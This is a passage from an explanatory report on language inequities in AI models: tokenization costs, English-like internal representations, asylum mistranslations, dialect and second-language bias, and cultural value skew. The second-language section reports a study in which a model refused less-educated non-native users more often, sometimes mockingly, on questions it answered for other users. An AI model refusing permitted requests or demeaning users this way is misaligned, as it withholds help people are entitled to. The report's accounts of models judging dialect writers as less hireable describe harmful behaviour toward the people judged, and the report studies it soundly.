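3. Repeat until the vocabulary is full, often at 100,000 tokens or more.

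If most of the tokenizer's training sample is English, most of the merges produce pieces of English words. A common English word then becomes one token, while a common Amharic word stays split into several. An Amharic character also takes three bytes, compared with one for an English letter, so without merges an Amharic word can have more tokens than characters.

*Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) compares languages by the ratio

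*R* = tokens in the other language / tokens in English

for texts with the same content. At a fixed price per token, the cost rises by the same multiple, as *The African Language Tax* (2026) points out. For French, *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026) gives an *R* of 1.41 with the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 3. For Lao, Han and colleagues found an *R* of nearly 7.0 with the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-5. Take the sentence "Please tell the clinic that my daughter has had a high fever since Tuesday and cannot keep food down", which is about 20 tokens in English. The table applies these average ratios to it, with 7 for Lao, so the counts for an actual translation would differ somewhat. The two ratios come from different tokenizers, so the columns do not describe a single model. For all three languages, the table uses GPT-4o's price of $2.50 per million input tokens and assumes that the model writes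 50 tokens a second.

| | English | French | Lao |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tokens in the sentence | 20 | 28 | 140 |
| Price of reading a million such sentences | $50 | $70 | $350 |
| Time to write a reply of 200 English tokens, or its equivalent | 4 seconds | 6 seconds | 28 seconds |
| Content that fits in 128,000 tokens, measured in English tokens | 128,000 | 91,000 | 18,000 |

The last row is a 128,000-token limit divided by *R*. The limit is the same for every language, but a Lao speaker reaches it with about a seventh as much content as an English speaker. A long medical file that fits in English may have to be split into pieces in Lao.

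Much of this penalty depends on how developers choose the vocabulary. With the tokenizer of Gemini 3 Pro, Han and colleagues found a ratio of only 2.3 for Lao. However, a tokenizer can also produce a low count by losing text. *Inherited Weights* (2026) found that the tokenizer of Tucano, a Portuguese model, replaced up to half of the text in some scripts with a marker for "unknown", which leaves the model unable to read that text.

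Well-resourced languages are also at a disadvantage. *The Invisible Language Tax* calculates that 128,000 tokens hold 24% to 37% less content in French than in English, depending on the tokenizer. Part of this gap comes from the text itself, since the French translations contained about 18% more characters. The paper also simulated a long conversation with a provider that charges a higher rate once the prompt passes a certain length. The French version passed that length at turn 29 and the English version at turn 41, and between those turns each French turn cost 2.8 times as much as the English one.

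The difference in token use depends on the task. In Kuang and colleagues' tests, agents working in low-resource languages used 1.69 to 2.06 times as many input tokens as they did in English on the same tasks, with a similar number of turns. People with flat-rate subscriptions don't pay more, but they may reach a usage limit sooner.

It is less clear how much tokenization reduces accuracy, because the languages that break into many tokens are often those with little training text. Ilocano helps to separate the two causes because it uses the Latin alphabet, which tokenizers generally handle well, but Gemma 3 27B solved only 68.8% of the maths problems in Ilocano, compared with 96.0% in English. Scarce training text can evidently reduce accuracy considerably even when the script is common. *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (Ahia, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), which predates the latest tokenizers,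 found that speakers of many languages paid OpenAI more and got poorer results.

### English as an intermediate step

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which transforms the numbers that represent the text. Normally the model converts only the last layer's numbers into a word. With a technique called the logit lens, researchers apply the same conversion to an earlier layer to see which word the model would produce if it stopped there.

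*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) examines how models process sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. For words that carry much of the meaning, the models' internal representations first came close to English words and only later to words in the target language. The researchers also changed these representations to push the output in a chosen direction. This worked better when they calculated the change from English text, even though the input and output were in another language. The second result is stronger evidence because it shows that the English-like representations affect what the model writes.

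A model's intermediate language seems to follow its training data. Llama 2 relies on English internally, but LLM-jp, which learned from Japanese and English text, leans towards Japanese, according to research cited in *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025).

Researchers disagree about how to describe newer models. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* cites a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku as evidence of concepts that belong to no particular language. *LinguaMap* (2026) cites work by the same team as evidence that models often default to English. Both could be true if languages share most concepts inside the model but English has the strongest connection to them. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) supports the idea of shared concepts, describing a shared representation that the model later turns into a specific language.

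The logit lens can only give words from the model's vocabulary, so a concept shared by all languages may look English merely because the nearest word is English. These findings therefore do not mean that a model translates every question into English. Sharing concepts across languages is also not necessarily harmful, since it probably allows a model to use a fact from an English text when it answers in Yoruba. This may be why the gap in accuracy is so much smaller than the gap in the amount of training text.

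Translations may still suffer when English lacks a distinction that another language makes. French has a familiar and a polite word for "you", and a model that translates from French to Chinese through an English-like stage could lose the difference. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* cites evidence that translating through English in this way reduces quality.

Models also tend to do better when they write out their reasoning in English. In two tests by Han and colleagues, this gave equal or better accuracy than reasoning in the language of the question, and it generally helped most with questions in low-resource languages. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it made almost no difference in maths. These results fit the idea that models use English as an intermediary but don't prove it, since a model that simply writes better in English would show the same pattern.

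### Consequences for asylum seekers

Some of the best-documented harm comes from translation tools that predate today's models. In 2020, the translator Uma Mirkhail worked with a Pashto-speaking Afghan refugee whose asylum claim a US court had denied because her written application did not match her interviews. Boing Boing's *AI translation puts asylum seekers in jeopardy* (2023) describes the case, citing an investigation by the news site Rest of World. An automated translation tool had allegedly changed "I" to "we" in her written statement, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 532*. Officials who compare the two accounts may take such a change as a sign of lying.

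A second case involved Spanish, one of the best-resourced languages. Futurism, citing The Guardian, reports that a translation tool mistranslated a word in a woman's application as "boss", and her claim failed. More training text does not rule out such errors, because the right meaning may depend on who is speaking and about whom.

How often such errors occur is uncertain. One translator estimated that machine translation had caused problems in 40% of the Afghan asylum cases he had worked on, according to The Star's *AI's 'insane' translation mistakes endanger US asylum cases* (2023). He worked with Respond Crisis Translation, a group that helps asylum seekers, so he may have seen more troubled cases than usual. The journalist Andrew Deck told PBS that another of the group's translators had described to him how the tools struggled with military ranks in Pashto and Dari.

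In March 2023, OpenAI prohibited the use of ChatGPT for high-risk government decisions, including those on migration and asylum, according to the Rest of World report in the AI Incident Database. Courts have nevertheless handled some cases with machine translation and no human interpreter, the Lowy Institute reports. Current models probably make fewer mistakes than the tools of 2020, but their translations are more fluent, and a lawyer who can't read Pashto has little chance of noticing a wrong pronoun in them.

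## How do models judge people who write in a dialect or a second language?

Language models tend to rate people who write in a dialect as less educated and less employable than people who write the same thing in the standard language. Researchers have found this in both older models and models from 2025. People who write in a second language often get somewhat worse answers, perhaps partly because their requests are less clear. Most of the evidence comes from artificial tests, which are better for showing that a bias exists than for predicting how many people lose a job because of it.

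### African American English

African American English is a dialect with its own consistent grammar. "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", for example, describes something that happens regularly. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues tested what models infer about people who write this way. They adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers' character.

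The team took 2,019 tweets in African American English and their translations into standard American English. They inserted each text into a sentence such as "A person who says … tends to be" and recorded how probable the model found various next words. No prompt mentioned race. The score for a word *x* is the average, over all pairs, of

log [*P*(*x* | dialect text) / *P*(*x* | standard text)]

If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 2% after the dialect version and 1% after the standard version, that pair scores log 2, or about 0.69. A positive average across all pairs means the model links the word to the dialect. The team also ran the test on unrelated tweets in the two dialects, got similar results and reported both sets of results together.

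*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, a 2024 preprint, tested 12 versions of five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The adjectives that GPT-4 linked most strongly to African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the researchers asked openly about African Americans, GPT-4's top adjectives were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant".

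The models also matched the writers to jobs, linking the dialect most strongly to jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and least to those such as psychologist, professor and economist. Jobs more strongly linked to the dialect tended to be less prestigious, although the strength of the link accounted for only about 19% of the variation in prestige.

In a mock trial, the models had to convict or acquit someone of an unspecified crime, with a single text by the defendant as the only evidence. They convicted 68.7% of the dialect writers and 62.1% of the standard writers. When the crime was first-degree murder and the choice was between life and death, they chose death for 27.7% of the dialect writers and 22.8% of the standard writers. A text such as a tweet about a bad dream is not evidence of any crime, so the rates are useful only for comparing the two groups.

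Hofmann and colleagues tested whether the models were responding to errors or to dialects in general by using garbled standard English and other dialects, such as Appalachian English. They concluded that neither explanation could account for the stereotypes. Poor comprehension does not explain the results well either, because the larger models understood African American English better but showed more prejudice against its speakers.

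The team thinks the open statements are milder because people recognise open racism. Developers filter it out of the training text, and raters mark it down in post-training. Few people notice when a model rates someone lower for writing "ain't", so this bias goes uncorrected. A comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which was trained with human feedback, supports this explanation. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the adjectives for African Americans rose from −0.22 to 1.05. For writers of the dialect, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, which is not a significant change. This is only one pair of models, but it fits the idea that post-training changed how the model described a group without changing what it inferred from a person's writing.

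### Newer models

The prejudice against the dialect has persisted through several generations of models. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models between January and March 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. He wrote 15 short self-introductions and 20 messages in both dialects and had the models answer yes-or-no questions about them. All 19 models judged the writer hireable less often when the text was in the dialect, by an average of 30.5 percentage points. Sixteen rated the dialect writers as less intelligent, and 18 rated the dialect texts as more toxic.

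The largest gap, 77 points, was for professional tone. This gap is weaker evidence of prejudice than the others, since many people would also call a text with "ain't" and "gon'" informal. The sample of texts is also small, and Törnberg added the dialect features systematically, so the texts may contain more of them than most people's writing does.

In a second experiment, Törnberg changed only the first name in short biographies, and the models' hiring judgements reversed. All 19 models rated people with typically Black names as slightly more hireable than people with typically white names, by 3.1 points on average. Studies that send matched applications to human employers have usually found the opposite. He suspects that developers have overcorrected the kind of discrimination that auditors most often look for. Other stereotypes remained, with 18 of the models rating the people with Black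 names as less self-disciplined.

*Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) reports another mixed result, from only 15 pairs of sentences. Asked to choose between janitor and software engineer for each writer, Claude Haiku chose janitor for 14 of the 15 dialect sentences but split almost evenly on the standard ones. But when asked how likely the writers were to get into trouble, all three models tested nearly always answered "unlikely" for both dialects. The link with crime may have weakened, or models may only have learned how to answer that question.

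### Seven German dialects

African American English is tied to race and to the history of the United States, so findings about it might not apply to other dialects. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, studied Low German, North Frisian, Saterfrisian, Ripuarian, Rhine Franconian, Alemannic and Bavarian. They took 50 Wikipedia articles in each, 350 in all. GPT-4o translated them into standard German, and a native speaker checked and corrected every translation.

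The team tested ten models: GPT-5 Mini, a German-language model called Leo-HessianAI, and two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 3 and Aya Expanse. They chose six traits that, according to earlier research, Germans associate with dialect speakers: uneducated, careless, closed-minded, hot-tempered, rural and friendly.

In the association task, a model reads a text by "Writer A" and a text by "Writer B", one in dialect and one in standard German. It then assigns each of ten adjectives to one of the writers. Five of the adjectives express the trait, such as "illiterate", and five its opposite, such as "scholarly". The score is

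score = *D*_t / (*D*_t + *D*_o) + *S*_o / (*S*_t + *S*_o) − 1

Here *D*_t and *D*_o are the numbers of trait and opposite adjectives that the dialect writer receives, and *S*_t and *S*_o are the same for the standard writer. The paper gives three examples for the trait "uneducated":

| "Uneducated" adjectives among the dialect writer's five | "Educated" adjectives among the standard writer's five | Score |
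|---|---|---:|
| 5 | 5 | 5/5 + 5/5 − 1 = 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2/5 + 3/5 − 1 = 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0/5 + 0/5 − 1 = −1 |

The middle example only illustrates the arithmetic, because it uses four adjectives of one kind and six of the other. With five of each, a model would score zero if, for example, it gave the dialect writer two of each kind and the standard writer three of each. If it followed the stereotype for all but one adjective of each kind, it would score 4/5 + 4/5 − 1 = 0.6.

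In the decision task, the model writes short profiles of the two writers and then recommends, for instance, which one should go to a job stall for psychiatrists and which to a stall for farmworkers. A stereotypical decision counts as +1 and the reverse as −1, so an average of 0.5 means 75 out of 100 decisions followed the stereotype.

In both tasks, nearly every model showed a significant bias on nearly every trait. GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 for "uneducated" in the association task, the highest possible score. In the decision task it scored 0.91, meaning it gave the dialect writer the job that needs less education in about 95 of every 100 decisions. The table shows how results varied by trait. The decision columns give effect sizes (the average score divided by its standard deviation). By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

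| Trait | Association score, Llama 3.1 70B | Decision effect, Llama 3.1 70B | Decision effect, Qwen 2.5 72B | Decision effect, Aya Expanse 8B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Uneducated | 0.90 | 1.02 | 1.15 | 0.15 |
| Careless | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| Closed-minded | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Hot-tempered | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| Rural | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Friendly | −0.05 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.17 |

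"Friendly" is the only positive trait among the six, and the models were inconsistent about it. In the decision task, they treated dialect writers as friendlier, as Germans tend to. In the association task, 14 of the 20 results for this trait were significant, and nine of those linked the dialect writer to "unfriendly".

The small Aya model shows much weaker effects, and larger models are generally more biased. In the decision task with dialect texts, the larger model of a family was more biased in all 22 comparisons where the difference was significant. Bui and colleagues suggest that this is because larger models know more about the world, including its stereotypes.

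To check whether the models simply took dialect for bad spelling, the researchers also garbled the standard German texts, changing about half of the words, and compared each garbled text with its original. The bias against dialect was stronger than the bias against garbled text except on friendliness, though the difference was not significant for every model and trait. Results differed little among the seven dialects.

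### Naming a dialect and showing it

Bui and colleagues ran both tasks again without any texts. The prompt only stated that one writer "writes in standard German" and the other in, for example, the Alemannic dialect. Labeling the writers this way usually produced more bias than the dialect texts did. In the decision task, the two versions differed significantly in 52 of 60 comparisons, and the label produced the stronger bias in 88% of those 52. In the association task, they differed significantly in 44 comparisons, and the label produced the stronger bias in 70% of them.

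Hofmann and colleagues named a racial group, while Bui and colleagues named a way of writing, which may explain why their findings seem opposite. Developers have worked hard to stop models from making insulting statements about Black people, but have probably worked much less on statements about people who write in Bavarian.

The design may also explain part of the difference. A label gives the model no other information about the writer, whereas the texts were encyclopedia articles. Someone who writes about the boundary between two layers of the atmosphere seems educated in any dialect, so the content may have offset some of the stereotype.

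Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, tested whether naming the dialect changes models' bias against African American English. Three models rated the tweets from the 2024 study on 12 traits. When the models rated each tweet separately, naming the dialect slightly reduced the bias in two of them. When they rated the two versions of a tweet together, naming the dialect increased the bias in two of the three.

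Safeguards that developers tune to named groups can miss bias against a dialect. An auditor who swaps "Emily" for "Lakisha" in a set of applications might find no discrimination, or even a small advantage for Lakisha, while the same model marks down applicants who write as many Black Americans speak. Removing names would not fix this. In Törnberg's experiments, a Black-associated name slightly raised the hiring rating and the dialect lowered it by about ten times as much, so anonymous screening could even leave a Black applicant who writes in dialect slightly worse off. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different texts.

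### People who write in a second language

Someone who writes to a chatbot in a second language might get a worse answer because the request is harder to understand, or because the model treats the person differently once it infers, or is told, that English is not their first language.

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, isolated the second reason. They kept the questions identical and preceded them with a short biography of the user. GPT-4, Claude Opus and the small Llama 3 8B all did worse on a test of common misconceptions when the biography described a non-native speaker. Scores dropped most for users who also had little education. Claude refused to answer these users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% without a biography.

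When Claude refused less educated users, its tone was condescending or mocking in about 44% of cases, and it sometimes imitated broken English. In other cases it declined because a question seemed too technical for someone from a small village, although it answered the same question correctly for other users. A language model wrote most of the user biographies, and the team acknowledges that they were caricatures. The models date from 2024, so the rates should not be applied to current ones. But chatbots that store details about their users now have similar information without being given a biography.

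In *Native Design Bias*, Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2024) used prompts written by 124 native and non-native speakers of English. The non-native speakers got worse answers more often, and the answers were worse still when the model recognised or was told that the writer was not a native speaker. This suggests that both the wording of the prompt and the model's identification of the writer as non-native play a part.

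In a newer and much larger experiment, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) looked only at the wording. Their paper, *Lost in Translation*, has the same main title as Kumar's. They took requests that Chinese users had made to chatbots, mostly for help with writing. A language model translated each request into English several times, at four levels of skill in each of five areas: content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar, and mechanics such as spelling and punctuation. The researchers gave 5,000 of these versions to 34 open models and had another model grade the answers from one to five.

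Each step up in an area went with an improvement of 0.04 to 0.14 points. The three steps from the lowest level to the highest in one area would therefore add roughly 0.1 to 0.4 points, while a model ten times as large gained about 0.2. The models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes into their answers, but when a request was poorly organised or had a limited vocabulary, the answer tended to have the same weakness. This matters to people who use a chatbot to write better English than they can alone.

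The result is better evidence that models give learners worse answers than that they are prejudiced against them, because a request with poorly developed content gives the model less to work with, and a human assistant would also do worse with it. A machine produced the mistakes, which may differ from those real learners make. The model that graded the answers also agreed only moderately with human graders (a correlation of 0.55).

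### AI-text detectors

Software that teachers and editors use to check whether an AI wrote a text can also wrongly flag the work of second-language writers. Many detectors measure how predictable the words are to a language model and treat very predictable text as machine-written. Second-language writers often rely on a smaller set of common words, which makes their writing more predictable.

In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University tested seven AI-text detectors on 91 essays from the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, and on essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged more than half of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated, but very few of the eighth-graders' essays. They flagged far fewer of the TOEFL essays after the team used ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary, which suggests that honest writers could avoid being flagged by using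 AI. Detectors have changed since then, so these rates don't show how current products perform. But any detector that relies mainly on how predictable a text is will likely make the same kind of mistake.

### From "Writer A" and "Writer B" to real hiring

In the German study, a model must choose between two people who differ only in dialect. The effects would probably be smaller in a real hiring process.

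Kondapally and colleagues found more bias when a model rated two tweets together than when it rated them separately. For the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, the average effect was 52% larger with joint rating, but some versions of Llama did not show the increase consistently. A system that scores applications one at a time would probably show less bias than the German results suggest. This may not hold for a system that ranks a shortlist, because ranking compares people.

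Forcing models to choose also adds to the measured bias. As Khan and colleagues showed with the value of human lives, an apparent preference can disappear when a model is allowed not to choose. Bui and colleagues tested this by letting eight of their models answer "none" or "both". The bias shrank but remained significant for almost all traits, so forced choice does not fully explain it. The size of the reduction in the association task means little, because they divided the score by one plus the number of neutral answers, so a single neutral answer cuts a score of 0.6 to 0.3.

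Real applications also contain much more information, so a model doesn't have to judge people by their writing alone. In the loan experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues, where applications included financial details, formal wording made only a small difference. Few people write job applications in Bavarian or in the style of a tweet, so dialect is more likely to reach an employer's system through a transcript of a spoken interview or an applicant's social media posts.

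In *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) tested models in a setting closer to real hiring. They recorded practice interviews with job seekers in India and in the UK and Ireland, removed names and places from the transcripts, and had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash score each one separately. Both models rated the Indian transcripts lower on hireability. The gap in GPT-4o's ratings was still 0.44 points on a five-point scale after the team adjusted for sentence length, vocabulary, readability, and hedging or assertive words. Swapping in names that signalled a different caste or region made no significant difference.

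More realistic interviews made it harder to identify the cause. The Indian participants were all students aged 18 to 23, while half of the others were 30 or older and may have had more work experience to talk about. The transcription software may also have made more mistakes with Indian accents. Without an independent measure of how good the answers were, nobody can tell how much of the 0.44 points is bias.

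A better test would take real interview transcripts, rewrite each one in a different dialect without changing its content, and run both versions through the system an employer uses. For grading, essays could replace the interviews, and the model should score them one at a time, as teachers usually do. The marking criteria would also matter, since standard English counts for more in an English essay than in a physics answer. It would help to have recruiters and teachers judge the same texts. Bui and colleagues cite research showing that dialect speakers already earn less and do worse in personnel selection, so a biased model may be replacing a biased person, and an employer needs to know which is more biased.

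## Whose values and countries do the answers favour?

On moral questions on which people around the world disagree, language models usually answer most like people in northern Europe and the English-speaking countries. When a model has to choose a country as an example, it mostly picks one where people speak the user's language. Otherwise, it most often picks Japan or the United States. When one model had to rank countries by how smart their people are, it put the rich ones at the top. These tendencies need not go together, since a model may take its examples from Japan without sharing the outlook of most Japanese people.

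### Answers to the World Values Survey

In 2024, Tao and colleagues compared five GPT models with people around the world on ten survey questions. All five gave answers close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, according to Czolgowski and Iyasele.

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) widened the comparison to seven models, 64 countries and eight prompt languages, using the World Values Survey, which has more than 1,000 respondents in each country. Czolgowski and Iyasele report that the models' answers matched those from the United States, Chile and Northern Ireland best, and those from Egypt, Myanmar, Libya and Bangladesh worst.

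Chile, a Spanish-speaking country in South America, does not fit a simple account of Western bias. Sukiennik and colleagues found that models pull their answers for all cultures towards a moderate global average, which may explain this. If so, a model could match a country well because people there tend to give moderate answers, even if it had learned little about them.

The developer's home country does not explain much either. Czolgowski and Iyasele had an American, a Polish and a Chinese model answer as people from those three countries, and none matched its own country best. The Chinese model, the small Qwen3-4B, was 0.436 away from the Chinese respondents on a scale from 0 to 1, the largest distance for any combination of model and country.

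### Everyday norms

Societies differ in manners as well as morals. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) uses a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated the acceptability of 15 behaviours, such as flirting or reading a newspaper, in ten situations. The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average ratings.

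The models understated the differences between societies, with estimates that varied less than half as much as the real ratings. They also poorly predicted which societies were stricter about a given behaviour, with an average correlation of only 0.23 to 0.33 between estimates and ratings. They did better on kissing and flirting, perhaps because people write more openly about what they find vulgar.

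The team then asked the models for ratings without naming a society. Three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth, the United States came second. But when the researchers compared these default ratings with people's actual ratings, the United States ranked only between 4th and 24th closest of the 90 societies. The models' default ratings therefore resemble their estimates for the United States more than they resemble Americans' own judgements of behaviour.

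### Does Claude's constitution carry a culture?

Anthropic trains Claude with a constitution, a written set of principles that the model uses to evaluate and revise its own answers. In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) examined whether such a document favours some cultures. The study asked Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, 55 questions from the World Values Survey on which countries disagree strongly, repeating each question five times.

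Claude's answers correlated most strongly with those of Germany (0.86), the Netherlands (0.85) and New Zealand (0.84). The United States came 14th, at 0.77. Pakistan (0.29) and Libya (0.28) had the lowest correlations. These correlations use only the survey's original answer format, though, and Khan and colleagues found that a different format can change a model's answers considerably.

Claude's position fell outside the range of the 90 countries' averages on 31 of the 47 questions with enough valid answers. For example, it rated the justifiability of homosexuality 10 out of 10, while the highest country average was 9.02. Pourdavood concludes that Claude holds positions "that no human population holds".

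This makes Claude sound more extreme than it is, because it compares one respondent with national averages. A country can average 10 only if everyone there answers 10, though many people in the most liberal countries presumably give that answer. On whether drug addicts would be acceptable neighbours, the only possible answers were 1 and 2, and the country averages ran from 1.01 to 1.64, so either answer would have put Claude outside the range. A fairer test would count how many individual respondents gave the same set of answers as Claude.

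Pourdavood also turned the 55 questions into requests for advice. The question about homosexuality became a message from a parent whose son had just come out as gay. Claude answered each request once with no location given, and once for each of 12 countries the user might be writing from. A second copy of Claude then estimated where the advice stood on the original survey scale. A human coder who checked 40 of the replies agreed closely with its estimates.

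Naming the country hardly changed the advice. The average effect size was 0.11, and even 0.2 counts as small. In three quarters of the comparisons for which survey data existed, the estimated position did not change. When it did, it moved towards the country's own values 60% of the time. Only 3.5% of replies deferred to the user's own culture or values. On gender and family, 80% of replies clearly recommended one side.

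Pourdavood suggests that the constitution pushes Claude to the ends of the scale. A principle such as "choose the response that is least discriminatory" has no stopping point, so a model that applies it consistently will choose the most tolerant answer available. This is plausible, but as Pourdavood acknowledges, the experiment cannot separate the constitution's effect from that of the pretraining text or human ratings. It also included no model trained without a constitution. Removing the instruction to answer as a survey respondent made Claude refuse more often (44% of the time instead of 15%) but barely changed the answers it did give. This suggests that the values come from training, but doesn't show which part of it. A developer could test the constitution's effect by training the same pretrained model on two constitutions written in different countries.

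Whether Claude should adapt its advice is a separate question. A universalist would want a gay teenager's father to get the same advice in Lagos as in Stockholm. A pluralist might object that the advice ignores the society the family has to live in. These positions may be partly compatible, because a model can apply the same values everywhere and still warn a user about local laws or the danger of violence. Pourdavood's measure covers only the values, so it would miss such a warning.

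### Advice on family and work

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten dilemmas on behalf of users from ten countries. In one, a newly married woman's husband expects her to give up her career. Two other language models scored the 840 replies from 1 (strongly collectivist, putting family or community first) to 5 (strongly individualist). The bias is then

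gap = score of the advice − score of the country

where the country's score comes from a related question in the World Values Survey.

On average, the advice was more individualist than the survey answers, with a gap of +0.76. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at +1.85. Only Japan had a negative gap (−0.43), which Jeripity Venkata attributes to an outdated stereotype of the Japanese as group-minded.

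The direction of the overall result is plausible, but the sizes are unreliable. On questioning authority, China scores 1.00 and Mexico 5.00. According to the paper, these are the ends of the survey's answer scale. If so, every Chinese respondent must have chosen one extreme and every Mexican respondent the other. More likely, the calculation stretched the differences between countries to fill the scale, in which case the gap compares scores on two scales that do not match.

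This problem also undermines the finding about Japan. Its country score is 5.00, the maximum, for four of the ten dilemmas, so no advice could score as more individualist than the country, and any advice that scored lower counted as a stereotype. Some of the survey questions are also only loosely related to the dilemmas. Advice on whether to see a therapist against the family's wishes, for example, was judged against a question about religion.

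One comparison avoids these problems because its three dilemmas were matched to the same survey question and therefore to the same country scores. The models' advice was more individualist than those scores when users wanted to defy their parents over a career or question a doctor, but less individualist (−0.26) when they wanted to challenge a manager. Jeripity Venkata suggests that the models learned to advise caution at work from human-resources guides and similar texts.

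The advice also appeared to vary with the user's stated country. For questions in English, replies averaged 3.05 for users who said they were from India and 4.40 for those who said they were from Germany. But the two judges' prompt included the user's country, so they may have scored similar advice differently. For Claude alone, the effect of naming a country was not clearly different from zero, which fits Pourdavood's result.

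### Forced rankings of places

For *The silicon gaze*, Kerche, Zook and Graham (2026) asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, 20.3 million questions between March and May 2025. Each question forced the model to favour one place over another. The questions covered 311 comparisons, including safety, bread, beauty and "better vibes", and places ranging from countries to neighbourhoods.

The procedure for countries was as follows:

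1. Name two of the 197 countries, ask which one has, say, smarter people, and instruct the model to pick one.
2. Ask again with the two names in reverse order.
3. Give a country one point if the model chose it both times, take one away if the model chose it neither time, and give both countries zero if the answers conflicted.
4. Repeat for every pair and add up the points, which can range from −196 to 196.

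When the model ranked countries by where people are "smarter", all the high-income countries were in the top group, most African countries were in the lowest, and Chad came last. Within Brazil, it ranked São Paulo far above Amazonas and Maranhão, northern states where most people are Black, mixed-race or Indigenous. In London, New York and Rio de Janeiro, it tended to rank people in whiter or richer neighbourhoods as more beautiful.

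The University of Oxford's *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026) summarises the result as a systematic preference for wealthier, Western regions. This fits many of the rankings, but Iran came first for poetry, Costa Rica came first for vibes, and Brazil and Nigeria both ranked high for music.

A ranking also conceals how strong each preference is. Kerche and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, to 0.1. If a model would normally choose between two names with probabilities *p* and *q*, then at temperature *T* it chooses the first with probability

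*p*^(1/*T*) / (*p*^(1/*T*) + *q*^(1/*T*))

At a temperature of 0.1, the exponent is 10, so a mild preference of 60% to 40% becomes 98% to 2%, which looks almost the same as a preference of 99% to 1%. A country that is slightly less likely than the others in every pair will therefore finish last, just as it would if the model strongly associated it with stupidity.

The instruction to pick one also removes the answer many users would see. When the researchers asked ChatGPT for the best country in the world in an ordinary conversation, it listed several criteria and named different countries for each. These were all rich and mostly Western, though, so the instruction does not explain the whole preference. Even with the instruction, about 16% of country comparisons ended in a tie or a refusal. These outcomes were most common for insulting questions, such as where people are uglier, and least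 common for questions about safety or political stability. Kerche and colleagues suspect that post-training taught the model to avoid judging people but not societies.

The team attributes the rankings to five overlapping kinds of bias, including a shortage of accessible text about some places and the repetition of clichés about others. It based these explanations on reading the maps and did not test statistically whether a country's rank correlates with its income or the amount of text about it. For some questions, such as which country is safer, a low rank may be accurate.

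### Japan as an example

For *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) wrote 1,320 questions about culture, such as "What traditional dances exist?", and translated them into 23 other languages. They left the place open in each question and told the model to choose one. Eight models answered, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3.2. Another model extracted the countries from the answers, with 98% accuracy in a manual check of 264 items.

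On average, 66% of answers were about a country where the question's language is official. The share ranged from 43% for Command R to 78% for GPT-4o mini. The table shows some of the languages, with 10,560 answers in each.

| Language of the question | Answers about a country where it is official | Mentions of Japan | Mentions of the United States | Average number of places per model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
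| English | 31% | 2,893 | 2,028 | 157 |
| Russian | 36% | 1,423 | 657 | 146 |
| French | 56% | 832 | 557 | 149 |
| Korean | 59% | 1,064 | 1,308 | 112 |
| Swahili | 78% | 230 | 389 | 89 |
| Assamese | 83% | 41 | 53 | 41 |

The preference for the user's own language area is often sensible, because someone who asks in Assamese about daily meals probably wants to hear about India. It works less well for languages that many countries share. France accounted for about 78% of the answers about French-speaking countries, although most countries where French is official are in Africa. A user in Dakar who asks in French about family life may well get an answer about France.

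Models also named fewer places in languages with less text online. The rank correlation between a language's share of Common Crawl, a web archive, and the number of places named in that language was 0.84. The low counts may partly reflect the models' weaker command of these languages. In Hausa, for example, 31% of the answers contained no identifiable country.

Outside the user's language area, Japan led with an average of 577 mentions per language, followed by the United States with 414, India with 197 and China with 170. Five of the eight models named Japan more often than the United States, two did the opposite, and Gemini named both equally often. Even in English, the models chose Japan more often than any English-speaking country.

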